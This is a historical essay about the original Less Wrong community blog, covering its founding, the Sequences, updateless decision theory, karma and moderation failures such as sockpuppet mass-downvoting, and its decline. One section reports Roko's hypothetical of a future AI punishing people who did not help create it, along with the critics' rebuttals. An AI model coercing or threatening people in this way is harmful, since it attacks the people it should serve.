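# The original Less Wrong (2009–2017): how the community blog worked, declined and was relaunched

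## Where Less Wrong came from, and who wrote it

Less Wrong was a community blog about human rationality, meaning how people form beliefs, where their reasoning goes wrong and what they can do about it. It opened in early 2009 and ran until 2017 on software derived from the link-sharing site Reddit, after which a new team relaunched it. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The blog's essays covered subjects including probability, cognitive psychology, quantum physics, ethics and procrastination. The site also became one of the main places where people who worried about AI met each other.

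Two organisations sponsored Less Wrong. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) credited the site to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. Another version of that text, preserved on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety research, also names the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit. In a December 2012 fundraising appeal, the Singularity Institute (2012) told donors that it maintained the site with help from the software company Trike Apps, and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content.

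### Why an AI nonprofit wanted a blog about rationality

Less Wrong's history starts with SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky created for discussing superintelligent AI and other drastic technologies. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to February 2000. The name stood for "shock level four". Yudkowsky (2000) explained in a message that a person's shock level measured which ideas they could take in stride, not which ones they had heard of.

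The conversations frustrated Yudkowsky. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former member recalls failing so badly at basic Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability based on evidence) that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem. This is one person's memory from two decades later, but it is consistent with the history page on LessWrong. According to that page, Yudkowsky went quiet on the list to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and then turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He hoped for a culture that would keep finding and training AI safety researchers while he returned to the research.

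Yudkowsky gave a further reason in 2011. He argued that research on AI risk loses out on support to a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless the audience already knows a few things about its own mind, such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a thousand victims as for a million. He added that the institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

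It is hard to tell how much of that growth came from the blogging. Institute staff told Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

The site's role in recruiting is easier to see. In late 2009 Salamon posted *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, inviting readers to live and work with the institute, which would pay for room, board and, if needed, airfare. One reply came from an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school and had seen many of the essays and videos, but was only now taking in that people were working on existential risk as a real problem. The fellowships cost about $15,000 a month, and staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations.

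### From Overcoming Bias to Less Wrong

Yudkowsky's teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started in November 2006 under the auspices of FHI. An early list of contributors had 21 names, including FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the blog. Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 because he guessed that a daily deadline would make him write faster (Yudkowsky, 2008). The blog soon had about 250,000 pageviews a month.

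In November 2008 both men wanted to cut back. Yudkowsky (2008) gave readers three options in *Whither OB?*: find seven authors who could each write one good post a week, open the site to reader contributions, or close it and keep the archive online. He leaned towards opening the site, in a hybrid form that would keep the old blog going at a slower pace. His best evidence for this was that a reader, Kai Chang, had written the blog's most popular post, about a professor who slipped one false statement into each lecture. FHI and the Singularity Institute had offered to pay for software.

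Many readers were doubtful. One thought an open forum would attract people who considered themselves rational but had no real wish to improve. Another said the blog was the "Robin and Eliezer show" and questioned whether it was worth remaking without them. Several pointed to Digg and Reddit as examples of what goes wrong when crowds choose what to read.

Under the first plan, from January 2009, readers would write and vote on Less Wrong, and editors would move the best posts to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page. The editors dropped that plan, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. A test version of Less Wrong went live on 26 February 2009 with *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong*, a post inviting readers to explain how they had come to care about rationality. At first, only administrators could publish posts. On 5 March Yudkowsky (2009), in *Posting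 now enabled*, opened publishing to any user whose comments had earned at least 20 upvotes.

Users at once asked whether a post could apply rational thinking to some other subject or had to be about rationality itself. Yudkowsky called allowing other subjects "a dangerous path to go down, at least for now", and told readers to demand more enlightenment from a post the further it strayed from rationality. Rice also notes an early ban on discussing AI and the Singularity Institute. The site was meant to produce AI safety researchers, but its founders evidently thought it had to become a site about thinking first.

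Yudkowsky then moved his old essays and their comments across to seed the new site, so Less Wrong holds posts and discussions older than itself. As late as 2017, one reader who found comments from before 2009 asked whether the founding year was a typo.

### The Sequences

Those imported essays are most of what users called the Sequences, a long series of posts that build on one another and that regular users were expected to have read. They came out in 2015 as Yudkowsky's book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In it, Bensinger (2015) counted 333 essays from 2006 to 2009, 58 of which had never belonged to a named sequence. The book has six parts. "Map and Territory" covers belief and evidence, and "How to Actually Change Your Mind" covers the ways people avoid doing so. "The Machine in the Ghost" is about minds, both evolved and artificial. "Mere Reality" covers physics and reductionism,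 "Mere Goodness" covers values, and "Becoming Stronger" is about improving one's own thinking.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* gives a sense of the writing. It opens with the old question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, because the air vibrates. Another says no, because no brain hears it. Yudkowsky points out that both would expect to find the tree lying in the same place, a recorder left beside it to play back the same thing, and an electroencephalograph attached to any brain in the world to show the same trace. They disagree about a word, but they expect the same result from anything that anyone could check in the forest.

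Yudkowsky then criticizes beliefs that look more respectable. In his example, a student learns from a professor that the (invented) novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional" author, and can repeat this in an exam without expecting to find anything in particular in Wilkinsen's books. The student's belief is connected only to other beliefs. Yudkowsky tells readers, "don't ask what to believe—ask what to anticipate". He compares a belief that predicts nothing to a tenant who pays no rent, and says the reader should evict it.

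The pragmatist philosophers and the logical positivists had earlier versions of the idea. Yudkowsky mostly changed how it was presented, adding a parable, a few physical tests, and a rule short enough to quote at someone in a comment thread. One reader objected that beliefs can benefit people in other ways, by comforting them or helping them get along with their neighbours. That is true, but it changes the question from whether a belief is accurate to whether it is useful to hold.

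Regulars prized this sort of shorthand. One of them argued in *Yes, a blog* that two strangers used to need days to find enough common ground for a productive abstract conversation, and that the Sequences now provided it, even for people who disagreed with them. A commenter replied that every group in history has thought itself exceptional, and that self-described rationalists should want better evidence before thinking the same of themselves. Another thought philosophy was better off without a leader and a canon. The post seems right that the Sequences made such conversations easier, but it doesn't show that the shared vocabulary was a good one, and a vocabulary that takes hundreds of essays to learn also keeps people out.

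In a 2016 survey of current and former readers, 23.3% had read all or almost all of the Sequences, while 36.3% had read less than a quarter of them or none. Yudkowsky (2015), who wrote the Sequences, said in the preface to the book that his coverage had huge gaps and that he had "picked all the wrong examples", though he still judged the result better than nothing.

### The other writers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who then wrote as Yvain, arrived within days of the opening. His "The Least Convenient Possible World", from 14 March 2009, describes a way people dodge hard questions. If someone is asked whether a surgeon may kill one healthy traveller and use the organs to save several patients, they may answer that the organs would be rejected. Alexander advises imagining the world in which the organs match perfectly, and then answering. On GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the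 archive, the post has 304 points and 204 comments, compared with 107 points for an essay Yudkowsky posted the evening before.

Luke Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog and later ran the Singularity Institute, specialised in turning academic research into practical advice. "How to Beat Procrastination" is based on a formula from the psychologist Piers Steel, in which motivation equals expectancy times value, divided by impulsiveness times delay. Readers can try to change each term. For "The Best Textbooks on Every Subject" he asked readers to recommend a book only if they had read at least two others on the same subject and could explain why their choice was better.

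Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk wrote one of the site's first posts. Salamon was the institute researcher who recruited the fellows, and she later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* summarises their argument: diseases grow more virulent where poor hygiene lets them jump easily between hosts, so perhaps ideas do too, and a community might need its own equivalent of washing hands. Alicorn wrote a 2010 sequence on "luminosity", her word for accurate knowledge of one's own mental states.

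Kaj Sotala wrote mainly about psychology and often used himself as an example. On the day posting opened, he commented that he had felt driven to upvote something bland because it already had a high score, and that he could no longer remember whether he had taken the vote back. Gwern Branwen was the site's most persistent compiler of data. In his analysis of Girl Scout cookies, he suggested that somebody look into the funding of the Singularity Institute, which sponsored the site. A reader with no ties to the institute did so in *SIAI* (2011), working through its tax filings. It is to the site's credit that people could scrutinize its sponsor's accounts there.

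### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, who had run a mailing list on the philosophy of possible worlds since 1998, produced probably the best piece of original research to come out of Less Wrong. It was in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. In the usual approach, an agent observes, revises its probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In August 2009 Dai proposed that the agent choose without revising its probabilities.

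The clearest case for doing so is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which another user, Vladimir Nesov, had posted that March. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices very reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you have to decide whether to pay.

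An agent that revises its probabilities knows that the heads branch is gone. Paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. Dai's agent instead asks which response does best as judged from before the toss:

- Pay on tails: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

So it pays. In the general version the agent is a program that receives an input X, containing everything it remembers and observes, and must return an output Y. For each possible Y it considers the complete histories E that the world might have, and it picks the Y that maximises

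Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here U(E) is the value of a history and P_Y(E) is its probability if the program answers X with Y. The agent never uses the fact that X has occurred to rule out histories. Its answer also determines what any copy or accurate simulation of the program will do, so a decision made on tails can affect a prize paid on heads.

The Singularity Institute had a practical interest in this. Before the coin toss, even the ordinary agent would rather be the kind that pays, and if it could rewrite its own code, it would become that kind. A theory that its own followers would abandon as soon as they could is a poor foundation for a machine that can modify itself. One of the main questions the institute described to Karnofsky was how such a machine could keep a constant goal.

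Much of the material came from discussion on the site. Within a week of Nesov's puzzle, Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher, combined it with a well-known problem about memory loss and probability. GreaterWrong lists his post with only 6 points but 34 comments. Dai presented the August proposal as a synthesis of ideas already under discussion on the site, and in February 2010 he pointed out a flaw in it. The flaw appears when Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each copy $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. A copy that works out only its own best answer has no reason to prefer either option, so both copies may pick A. The solution is to choose a whole policy, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", and then follow it. Visiting fellows at the institute were still formalising and revising the theory in early 2011.

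There are two serious objections. First, many people think that handing over $100 after the coin has landed is simply a loss, whatever one would have wanted beforehand. I do not think the arithmetic settles this, because the dispute is over whether what one wanted before the toss should still determine the choice. Second, to calculate P_Y, the agent must work out what would follow if its own fixed program returned an answer that it may not actually return. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition" component but did not specify how it would work.

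### What the public read

None of this was what brought most visitors to the site. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* (2017) ranks the posts by pageviews, and these are the first ten:

| Post | Unique pageviews, in thousands | All pageviews, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Don't Get Offended | 128 | 681 |
| How to Be Happy | 482 | 551 |
| How to Beat Procrastination | 342 | 378 |
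| The Best Textbooks on Every Subject | 233 | 266 |
| Do you have High-Functioning Asperger's Syndrome? | 168 | 188 |
| Superhero Bias | 154 | 169 |
| The Quantum Physics Sequence | 130 | 157 |
| Bayesian Judo | 126 | 140 |
| An Alien God | 113 | 125 |
| An Intuitive Explanation of Quantum Mechanics | 106 | 123 |

The top entry, "Don't Get Offended", puzzled regulars because it had a vote total of only 32 and the editors had never promoted it to the front page. A commenter pointed out that it ranked highly on Google for its own title, which is a phrase people search for. Its first place is a little misleading, because it ranks seventh by unique pageviews, which count repeat views within one visit only once. "How to Be Happy" is well ahead of everything else by that measure. The next three posts in the table are by Muehlhauser, who wrote self-help with footnotes and was the site's most widely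 read author by this table's ranking. A post on exam cutoffs made the top twenty with a vote total of 4, while Alexander's essay on inconvenient worlds, with 304 points, did not.

Still, it is easy to overstate the gap between regulars and the public. Yudkowsky first published half of the top twenty on Overcoming Bias, as essays, stories or sequence pages, and the count leaves out everyone who read them there.

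The biggest single source of readers was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky began publishing in February 2010. In it, Harry is raised by an adoptive father who is a scientist, and he arrives at the school of magic determined to study magic by experiment. In the 2016 survey, 542 respondents (26.4%) said they had found Less Wrong through the novel. Links from elsewhere came second, with 275 (13.4%). The respondents were people still attached to the community in 2016, so the survey probably undercounts early users who had left, and the novel's share over the site's whole life can't be determined from it.

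Some of those readers went on to support the institute. Rice records that MIRI asked nearly all of its donors of more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and four named the novel. The novel's last chapter appeared on 14 March 2015, and Bensinger timed the release of the collected Sequences to coincide with it.

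## How posting, voting and moderation worked, and how they failed

Less Wrong ran on a copy of Reddit's code from 2008. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*, Trike Apps, a Melbourne consultancy, built and maintained the site. Its developers worked on it part-time. The site took threaded comments, upvotes and downvotes, and karma from Reddit. Karma was a running total of the votes on each user's writing. Reddit used votes mainly to rank links, but Less Wrong also used them to determine who could publish essays and who could downvote others.

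### From draft to front page

To post, a user clicked "Create new article", wrote a private draft, and chose one of two sections from a menu, Discussion or Main. Discussion was for links, questions and rough ideas, and anyone with a few points of karma could publish there. Main was for longer, more careful work and still required 20 karma, the original threshold. The site had opened with a single section, plus "open threads" where people could comment on anything. Trike added Discussion in 2010, after users complained about the open threads.

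Editors chose which Main articles to promote to the front page, looking for "substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity, and importance". A promoted article showed its score in a green disk instead of a grey circle. Authors could move posts between sections, so a cautious author could publish in Discussion first and move the post to Main if it got good votes.

The karma rules changed several times in the first weeks. At first, every comment started with an automatic upvote from its author, so users could earn the right to post by writing 20 comments, even if nobody else voted on them. Yudkowsky considered fixing this a low priority, but users lost the ability to vote for themselves on 8 April, as he announced in *Zero-based karma coming through* (2009).

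A Trike developer then limited each user's downvotes to the amount of karma they had, to stop people from registering new accounts and voting down everything they could find. Some regulars hit the limit unexpectedly, and the developer raised it to four times a user's karma. Upvotes stayed unlimited, and a commenter immediately pointed out that somebody could register several accounts, have them upvote one another, and use the resulting karma to cast downvotes. Paul Crowley, another user, listed algorithms designed to resist such attacks, including the one behind Google's search rankings. The commenter who had found the loophole asked, "Are we just chasing ghosts?" and was told that, for the moment, they were. The site was only weeks old, and nobody was attacking it.

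Trike also made each upvote on a post add ten points to its author's karma, and each downvote subtract ten. One user thought two or three points would be plenty, since posts already attracted more votes than comments did. Once Discussion existed, the tenfold weighting applied only in Main, so a post with a score of 7 earned its author 70 karma there and 7 in Discussion.

### Why Main emptied

The multiplier made posting to Main risky. An author whose article ended at −5 lost 50 karma in Main, compared with 5 in Discussion, and the wiki's FAQ warned that posting "something lame" to Main was a good way to end up with negative karma.

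It was also hard to know what belonged in Main. The guidance said a post might suit Main if it dealt with a core topic, seemed important, had taken its author a lot of work, was long or difficult, or contained something new. The more of these that applied, the better, but an author could never be sure that a post qualified. Maxwell's earlier draft of the *FAQ*, apparently from about 2012, has the same list. The later version adds that Main was for posts of roughly two thousand words or more, and that shorter ones had to be exceptionally good. That is clearer, but not encouraging to someone who already doubts that their post is good enough.

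Most authors posted in Discussion because it was safer. Scott Alexander later thought that hardly anyone had felt confident enough to post in Main, and that the few who did were sometimes the people who knew the site's norms least, whose posts then got the most exposure. The editors also stopped promoting articles.

Discussion was a poor substitute because it showed the newest posts first, whatever their scores, so an essay that had taken a month to write slid down the page as fast as a bare link. The site had a page of the highest-scoring posts, but the wiki listed it among "Site features you may not know about". In 2014 a user proposed in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* that the site drop open threads and welcome posts as short as a couple of sentences. Another user objected that Discussion would become like a Facebook wall and nobody would write anything decent for it.

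### The case for strict moderation

Yudkowsky wanted the site to remove bad contributions quickly. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, published in April 2009, he described how a good online community declines. A fool joins and the conversation gets a little worse, especially if others feel obliged to correct him. Existing members stay because they are already invested, but the community attracts fewer good newcomers. Then a second fool arrives and the two start talking to each other. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first, which makes the conversation worse still.

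Yudkowsky thought communities let this happen for two reasons. People who had learned their values at universities regarded censorship as a grave sin, without noticing that tuition fees and grading already kept disruptive people out of the seminar room. Communities also had an egalitarian instinct to stop any leader from getting too much power. The moderators he had watched doubted themselves far more than he would have doubted them, and he thought a community with truly abusive moderators was probably not worth saving.

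On Less Wrong, however, he left most of this work to the voters. He told readers who wanted to downvote a comment that seemed bad, but worried that they only disliked its conclusion or its author, to trust themselves, because nine times out of ten the comment really would be bad. "You have the downvote. Use it or USENET", he wrote, referring to the early network of discussion groups whose decline he remembered. He gave no evidence for that figure of nine in ten. The wiki's more cautious advice was not to vote solely on the basis of agreement.

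Later users argued over the essay whenever moderation came up. Some quoted it in support of banning people, while others thought that moderators who were also forum members usually handled punishment badly. Users also disagreed about whether moderators should follow published rules. When the moderator Nancy Lebovitz considered a numerical limit on downvotes in 2015, one user advised her to call herself a dictator and ban at whim, arguing that published rules only invite people to bend them. Another replied that Less Wrong was not her personal blog, and a third asked sarcastically whether countries should replace the rule of law with a benevolent philosopher-king. A head moderator of the relaunched site later agreed with most of Yudkowsky's call for more downvoting, but thought that voting alone could not protect a community.

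The original site never had the confident moderators described in the essay. At one point somebody gave moderator powers to the ten users with the most karma so that they could delete spam. Advertising spam was persistent enough to justify this and the small karma requirement in Discussion, but it is unclear how much of it there was. One moderator, who read nearly everything on the site, described being too timid to remove anything but spam because there was no guidance on what else to ban. When asked for guidelines, Yudkowsky answered that the problem needed a software fix. The fix, in 2012, deducted karma from users who replied to heavily downvoted comments. Critics complained that it penalised people writing useful rebuttals and gave anyone who wanted to reply a reason to upvote the bad comment first.

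### The deletion of Roko's post

Yudkowsky did sometimes act on his own judgement, most famously in July 2010. A user called Roko had posted an argument that drew on the decision theory readers were then developing. Roko argued that a future AI trying to do as much good as possible would prefer that people had built it sooner. It might therefore punish those who knew this and failed to help, because the expectation of punishment could have moved them to act. The threat could only work on someone who had thought about it, so if the argument was right, reading the post was dangerous.

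Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko in capital letters and banned discussion of the idea. He said at the time that thinking about such blackmail in detail could give an AI a motive to carry it out. He later explained that he had not believed Roko's version of the argument, but had not ruled out that some variant might work. He also thought that anyone who believed they had found an idea that harmed its readers should obviously not publish it.

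Critics thought the danger was imaginary because punishing people once the AI exists cannot make it exist any earlier, so it would gain nothing by following through. People who refuse to give in to such threats also give it no reason to make them. Critics also complained that the ban made outsiders think the site's founder took the threat seriously, kept these rebuttals off the site where people had first read the argument, and drew far more attention to the idea than one forum post would have. Under the name "Roko's basilisk", it became one of the best-known things about Less Wrong, and years later regulars were still complaining about how much of the site's Wikipedia article it took up.

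Yudkowsky's reasons might justify removing a post for a few days while people checked the argument, but they are a weak defence of a ban that lasted until October 2015, by which time anyone curious could read about the idea elsewhere.

### The norm against politics

Less Wrong discouraged party politics through what its wiki called "a community norm that semi-prohibits discussion of politics". Someone could use a political example to make a larger point about rationality, but should first read four of the site's essays about how badly people reason when defending their side, including Yudkowsky's "Politics is the Mind-Killer".

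Users enforced the norm against political debate mostly by voting. They still occasionally debated politics in open threads or dedicated threads, and Alexander later complained that nobody had explained the norm well or enforced it properly. *The Decline of Discussion* included a proposal to relax it in Discussion while still excluding current politicians and governments. A commenter who enjoyed political debate opposed this, expecting it to attract people who cared mainly about politics and had less to say about science or philosophy.

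Voters do not seem to have downvoted opinions just for being unpopular. One user compared commenters with similar far-right views and found that three who wrote politely had received 88%, 91% and 93% upvotes, while two abrasive ones had received 59% and 53%. The examples were hand-picked, but they suggest that tone mattered a lot. Voting worked much less well when one person cast a large share of the votes.

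### What mass downvoting could do

Mass downvoting meant going through a user's history and voting down comments regardless of what they said. Because the rule allowed four downvotes per point of karma, an account with just 10 karma could downvote every comment by a newcomer who had earned 40 karma from 40 comments scoring +1 each. Someone who also ran nine sockpuppets (extra accounts under other names), each with 10 karma, could downvote every comment ten times.

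| | Score of each comment | Newcomer's karma |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +1 | 40 |
| After one account | 0 | 0 |
| After ten accounts | −9 | −360 |

The first account's downvotes alone would take away the newcomer's right to post in Main and to cast downvotes. Once all ten accounts had downvoted, most readers would not see anything the newcomer had written, because the default settings hid comments that scored below −4.

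The sockpuppets could supply their own karma, as the commenter had foreseen in 2009. If each of the ten accounts writes two bland comments and the other nine upvote both, each account has 18 karma. Together they can then cast 720 downvotes without a single upvote from a real reader.

Experienced users could usually guess what had happened to them, but newcomers saw only the numbers and might well conclude that the whole community wanted them gone.

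### The Eugine_Nier case

Users had complained about downvoting since at least May 2013, when one returned after a few days away to find that their karma had fallen from more than 1,200 to −80. In April 2014 another user reported on the site's bug tracker that somebody was voting down about ten of their comments a day. Their karma had dropped from 605 to 515, and they said the moderators refused to look into it.

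The case that finally led to action began when a user named Jiro asked Trike to investigate. A developer found that one account had downvoted more than half of Jiro's comments, casting hundreds of votes. The next largest downvoter had cast 15. The developer regarded the response as the community's problem and sent the moderators some options, from asking for an explanation to imposing a ban. In June 2014 Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, published the developer's message with the names removed and asked readers what to do. Sotala was a moderator, but his instructions had covered only spam.

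Some replies defended the downvoter. One user argued that the site already limited downvotes by karma, so a person who had earned them could use them however they liked. A target of the campaign answered that this let one well-known user decide who stayed on the site, even when the community disagreed. Others suggested publishing statistics on the heaviest downvoters, or switching off the downvote button for a week to see what happened.

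On 2 July a user posted "Downvote stalkers: Driving members away from the LessWrong community?", reporting that people at meetups had told him they stopped writing after being mass-downvoted. The next day Sotala named the account as Eugine_Nier and banned it permanently. Trike's reports showed that the account had also targeted at least seven other users, and had downvoted one of them 26 times as often as anyone else had. Eugine_Nier, who often argued for right-wing positions, admitted the downvoting. He said that karma was failing to keep out weak material, so he was "weeding" out users who were not rational enough.

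That is close to what Yudkowsky had asked of voters in 2009, except that Yudkowsky had told readers to judge each comment, while Eugine_Nier judged the person and then voted on everything they had written. He had more than 9,000 karma, so the cap on downvotes still allowed him to cast over 36,000.

Most people in the thread welcomed the ban, but the objections were reasonable. No rule mentioned mass downvoting, and Sotala had relied on a clause about harassment in a policy on deleting content. Some of the targets would have preferred to remove the account's ability to vote and let it keep commenting. This would have fitted the offence better, but the software had no ready way to do it. Banned accounts could still vote until 24 July, three weeks after the ban.

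Other cases were less clear. Sotala found that a different account had given one user a net 1,625 downvotes. He only warned the account's owner, because the account seemed to have no other targets and the victim did not want a ban. Another user demanded that he reverse a suspected downvoting attack, but he refused. The largest totals from individual accounts in that case were 150, 74, 55 and 36, which might have come from several people who separately disliked the same comments.

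### The returns, and the end of downvoting

Eugine_Nier came back as Azathoth123, then VoiceofRa, then The_Lion and The_Lion2. Lebovitz banned VoiceofRa after finding more than 800 downvotes against three users. Each time, someone had to notice the pattern, ask Trike for data and compare the totals. Moderators grew tired of this, and the next account was soon active. Excluding spammers, they had banned fewer than one account a year on average.

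By 2016 the sockpuppets' owner could also use them to protect his own posts from downvotes. One user estimated that at least 20 people had tried to vote down one of the owner's recent posts, which still finished at about +20. That July a regular who had replied to Elo, a frequent target, found four comments in the thread at −10 each and his own karma at −15. He had built up his small total over years, and said he would probably leave if nobody fixed the problem.

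On 1 December 2016, Vaniver announced in *Downvotes temporarily disabled* that nobody could downvote any more. Downvoting was to stay off until administrators could see who had voted on comments, which would help them find the sockpuppets. More than two years after the first ban, they still could not look this up themselves.

The old code was much of the reason. Trike's developers could query the votes but had no authority over the community, and the moderators had no access to the database. One commenter on *Downvotes temporarily disabled* even claimed that nobody had both a stake in the site and direct access to its data. Undoing an attack was also awkward. In 2014 the developer could award a victim karma to restore the total, but the individual comments would keep their low scores and stay hidden. Editing the database directly was unsafe because the site kept a second copy of the data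 in memory that had to match.

Volunteers could contribute code, but first they had to get the site running on their own computers, which one programmer compared to a full-time job. He spent several hours of a weekend tracing how the program stored a single number for a user, without finding all the connections.

Several readers asked why Vaniver didn't require more karma for downvoting. The minimum was 10, and raising it to 100 or 1,000 would have been easy. Vaniver replied that even at 1,000, Eugine might have twenty accounts that qualified. A limit high enough to exclude them all might leave about 50 people able to downvote and 5,000 able to upvote. One user thought even that would be better than nothing, since those downvotes could decide whether a comment that was clearly bad but didn't deserve a ban ended up at +1 or −2.

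## How far the site declined, where people went, and why

Regulars had been arguing for years about whether Less Wrong was dying. In 2014 one of them charted monthly posts in Discussion and the karma they received. *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* shows the number of posts falling from 2011, though the trend over the final year is less clear. Total karma also fell, but the average per post stayed about the same.

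The charts leave out every post that scored zero or less, so the steady average may not mean that quality was steady. A growing share of bad posts would not show up in them, and neither would posts that mass downvoting had pushed below zero. Scores also depend on how many people vote. The charts' author guessed that the site had fewer visitors, who were spreading fewer votes over fewer posts.

Traffic figures that came out later do not support that guess for the early years. Rice, in *LessWrong analytics post*, published daily counts of pageviews and sessions (single visits, however many pages the visitor opens) from Google Analytics. Adding up the days gives these monthly totals:

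| Month | Pageviews | Sessions | Pages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | 769,841 | 232,396 | 3.3 |
| April 2012 | 971,248 | 315,618 | 3.1 |
| October 2012 | 807,077 | 310,449 | 2.6 |
| October 2013 | 639,586 | 254,617 | 2.5 |
| October 2014 | 559,961 | 240,557 | 2.3 |
| March 2015 | 712,735 | 291,454 | 2.4 |
| October 2015 | 423,465 | 207,698 | 2.0 |
| October 2016 | 295,445 | 164,824 | 1.8 |

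The site had more visits in October 2013 than in October 2011, even though people were posting less. Pageviews peaked in April 2012 at about 32,000 a day. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives the peak as "over 15,000 pageviews a day", which is less than half of that. The site was still averaging 18,000 a day in October 2014.

### Regulars and search visitors

Between April 2012 and October 2016, pageviews fell by 70% but sessions fell by only 48%, so people were still visiting but opening fewer pages per visit. Sessions also dropped after April 2012, but recovered and reached their own peak of about 339,000 in January 2013.

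The likely reason is that the site had both regulars and visitors who read one page and left. In Rice's file, the page of new Discussion posts had 2.4 million views, and only 19% of those began a visit. People mostly reached it from elsewhere on the site, as a regular would. "How to Be Happy", under its original address, had 426,000 views, and 86% of those began a visit. Of the visitors who started there, 89% left without opening another page. Most of them had probably come from a search engine.

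A made-up example shows how much this could matter. If regulars opened six pages per visit and everyone else averaged 1.2, the totals for April 2012 would mean about 123,000 visits by regulars and 192,000 by others, and those for October 2016 about 20,000 and 144,000. Visits by regulars would have fallen by more than 80%, and other visits by only a quarter.

Nobody measured those two averages, and they may have changed over time. The figures for individual pages cover the site's whole life, so they can't show how the mix of visitors changed year to year. Regulars might also have opened fewer pages because there were fewer new comments to check, or because they had started following links from Facebook to single posts. The figures suggest, but don't prove, that the site lost its regulars much faster than its search traffic.

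Data on logged-in users also show a decline. *Data Analysis of LW*, by a member of the team that later relaunched the site, found that most measures of activity peaked around 2011 and then held steady or fell slowly until 2015. The analysis calls the period that followed "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Until 2014, the median user visited on four or five days a month. Just before the relaunch, almost no one was commenting for the first time.

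The table shows a similar break in 2015. Sessions in March 2015 were only 8% below those of March 2012, although pageviews were 20% lower. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel ended that month, which probably raised the figures. By October, sessions had dropped by 29%. According to a history of Less Wrong on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, activity by 2015 was a fraction of what it had been. That may be true of writing, but not of readership early in the year.

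Comments may be a better measure of the site's health than posts. When *History of LessWrong* graphed both in 2018, one reader thought posts per day had stayed stable because people wanted attention, while comments per post had slowly declined. This doesn't quite match the 2014 charts, but those left out low-scoring posts and used a different data source. Another reader missed the days when the site got hundreds of comments a day and he had to write his own program to keep up with them.

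### Where people went

In 2013 Scott Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, where he could write about politics. It soon had a larger active following in the community than Less Wrong. Yudkowsky moved to Facebook and, according to the EA Forum, made fiction his main occupation around 2013. Others went to Tumblr, Twitter and private mailing lists.

Many people also came to know each other in person. One commenter on the 2014 charts passed on what a friend had said after volunteering for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and living among its supporters in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the friend, people became close friends at CFAR's workshops, then moved into shared houses or started companies together. Once they could talk over dinner or on a private list, they had little need for what the commenter called "the awkward blog/forum-site", and the friend now thought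 of Less Wrong as an archive.

A survey in 2016 asked people which communities they were active in:

| Community | Respondents active in it |
|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 |
| Less Wrong | 353 |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 |
| Less Wrong meetups | 215 |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 |
| Less Wrong Facebook group | 171 |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 |
| Effective Altruism Hub | 98 |

People could choose more than one, so the figures overlap. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the time and money available, attracted some of Less Wrong's members, but its forum did not replace Less Wrong. A commenter on *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* pointed out that Less Wrong still had five to ten times the EA Forum's traffic.

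### Did the community move or shrink?

Members often said that the community had moved and was as large as ever. At first glance, the surveys seem to support them. The survey reported in January 2015 had 1,503 responses in 27 days, compared with 1,636 in 40 days the year before. *2014 Survey Results* estimated that another 13 days, at about ten responses a day, would have brought the total to roughly 1,630, and found "no good evidence" of a falling population. The next survey, in May 2016, had 3,083 responses. Its organiser concluded that the community was "alive and kicking", but not on Less Wrong.

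The 2016 survey deliberately recruited from the diaspora, though, so it covered a different group of people. The breakdown of the answers also weakens the comparison. The number of respondents who had ever commented or posted on Less Wrong fell from 728 in the earlier survey to 668 in 2016, while the number who read the site without ever having registered rose from 528 to 1,120. About a thousand people skipped the question in 2016, and some of them may have been former writers, but people with a long history on Less Wrong seem less likely than others to have skipped it.

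Turnout also depends heavily on who advertises a survey and where. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists "About 300" responses for 2017, a drop of nine-tenths in about a year. The community probably didn't shrink that much in that time. When Screwtape ran a later survey, he advertised it in one place at a time and saw responses rise after each announcement.

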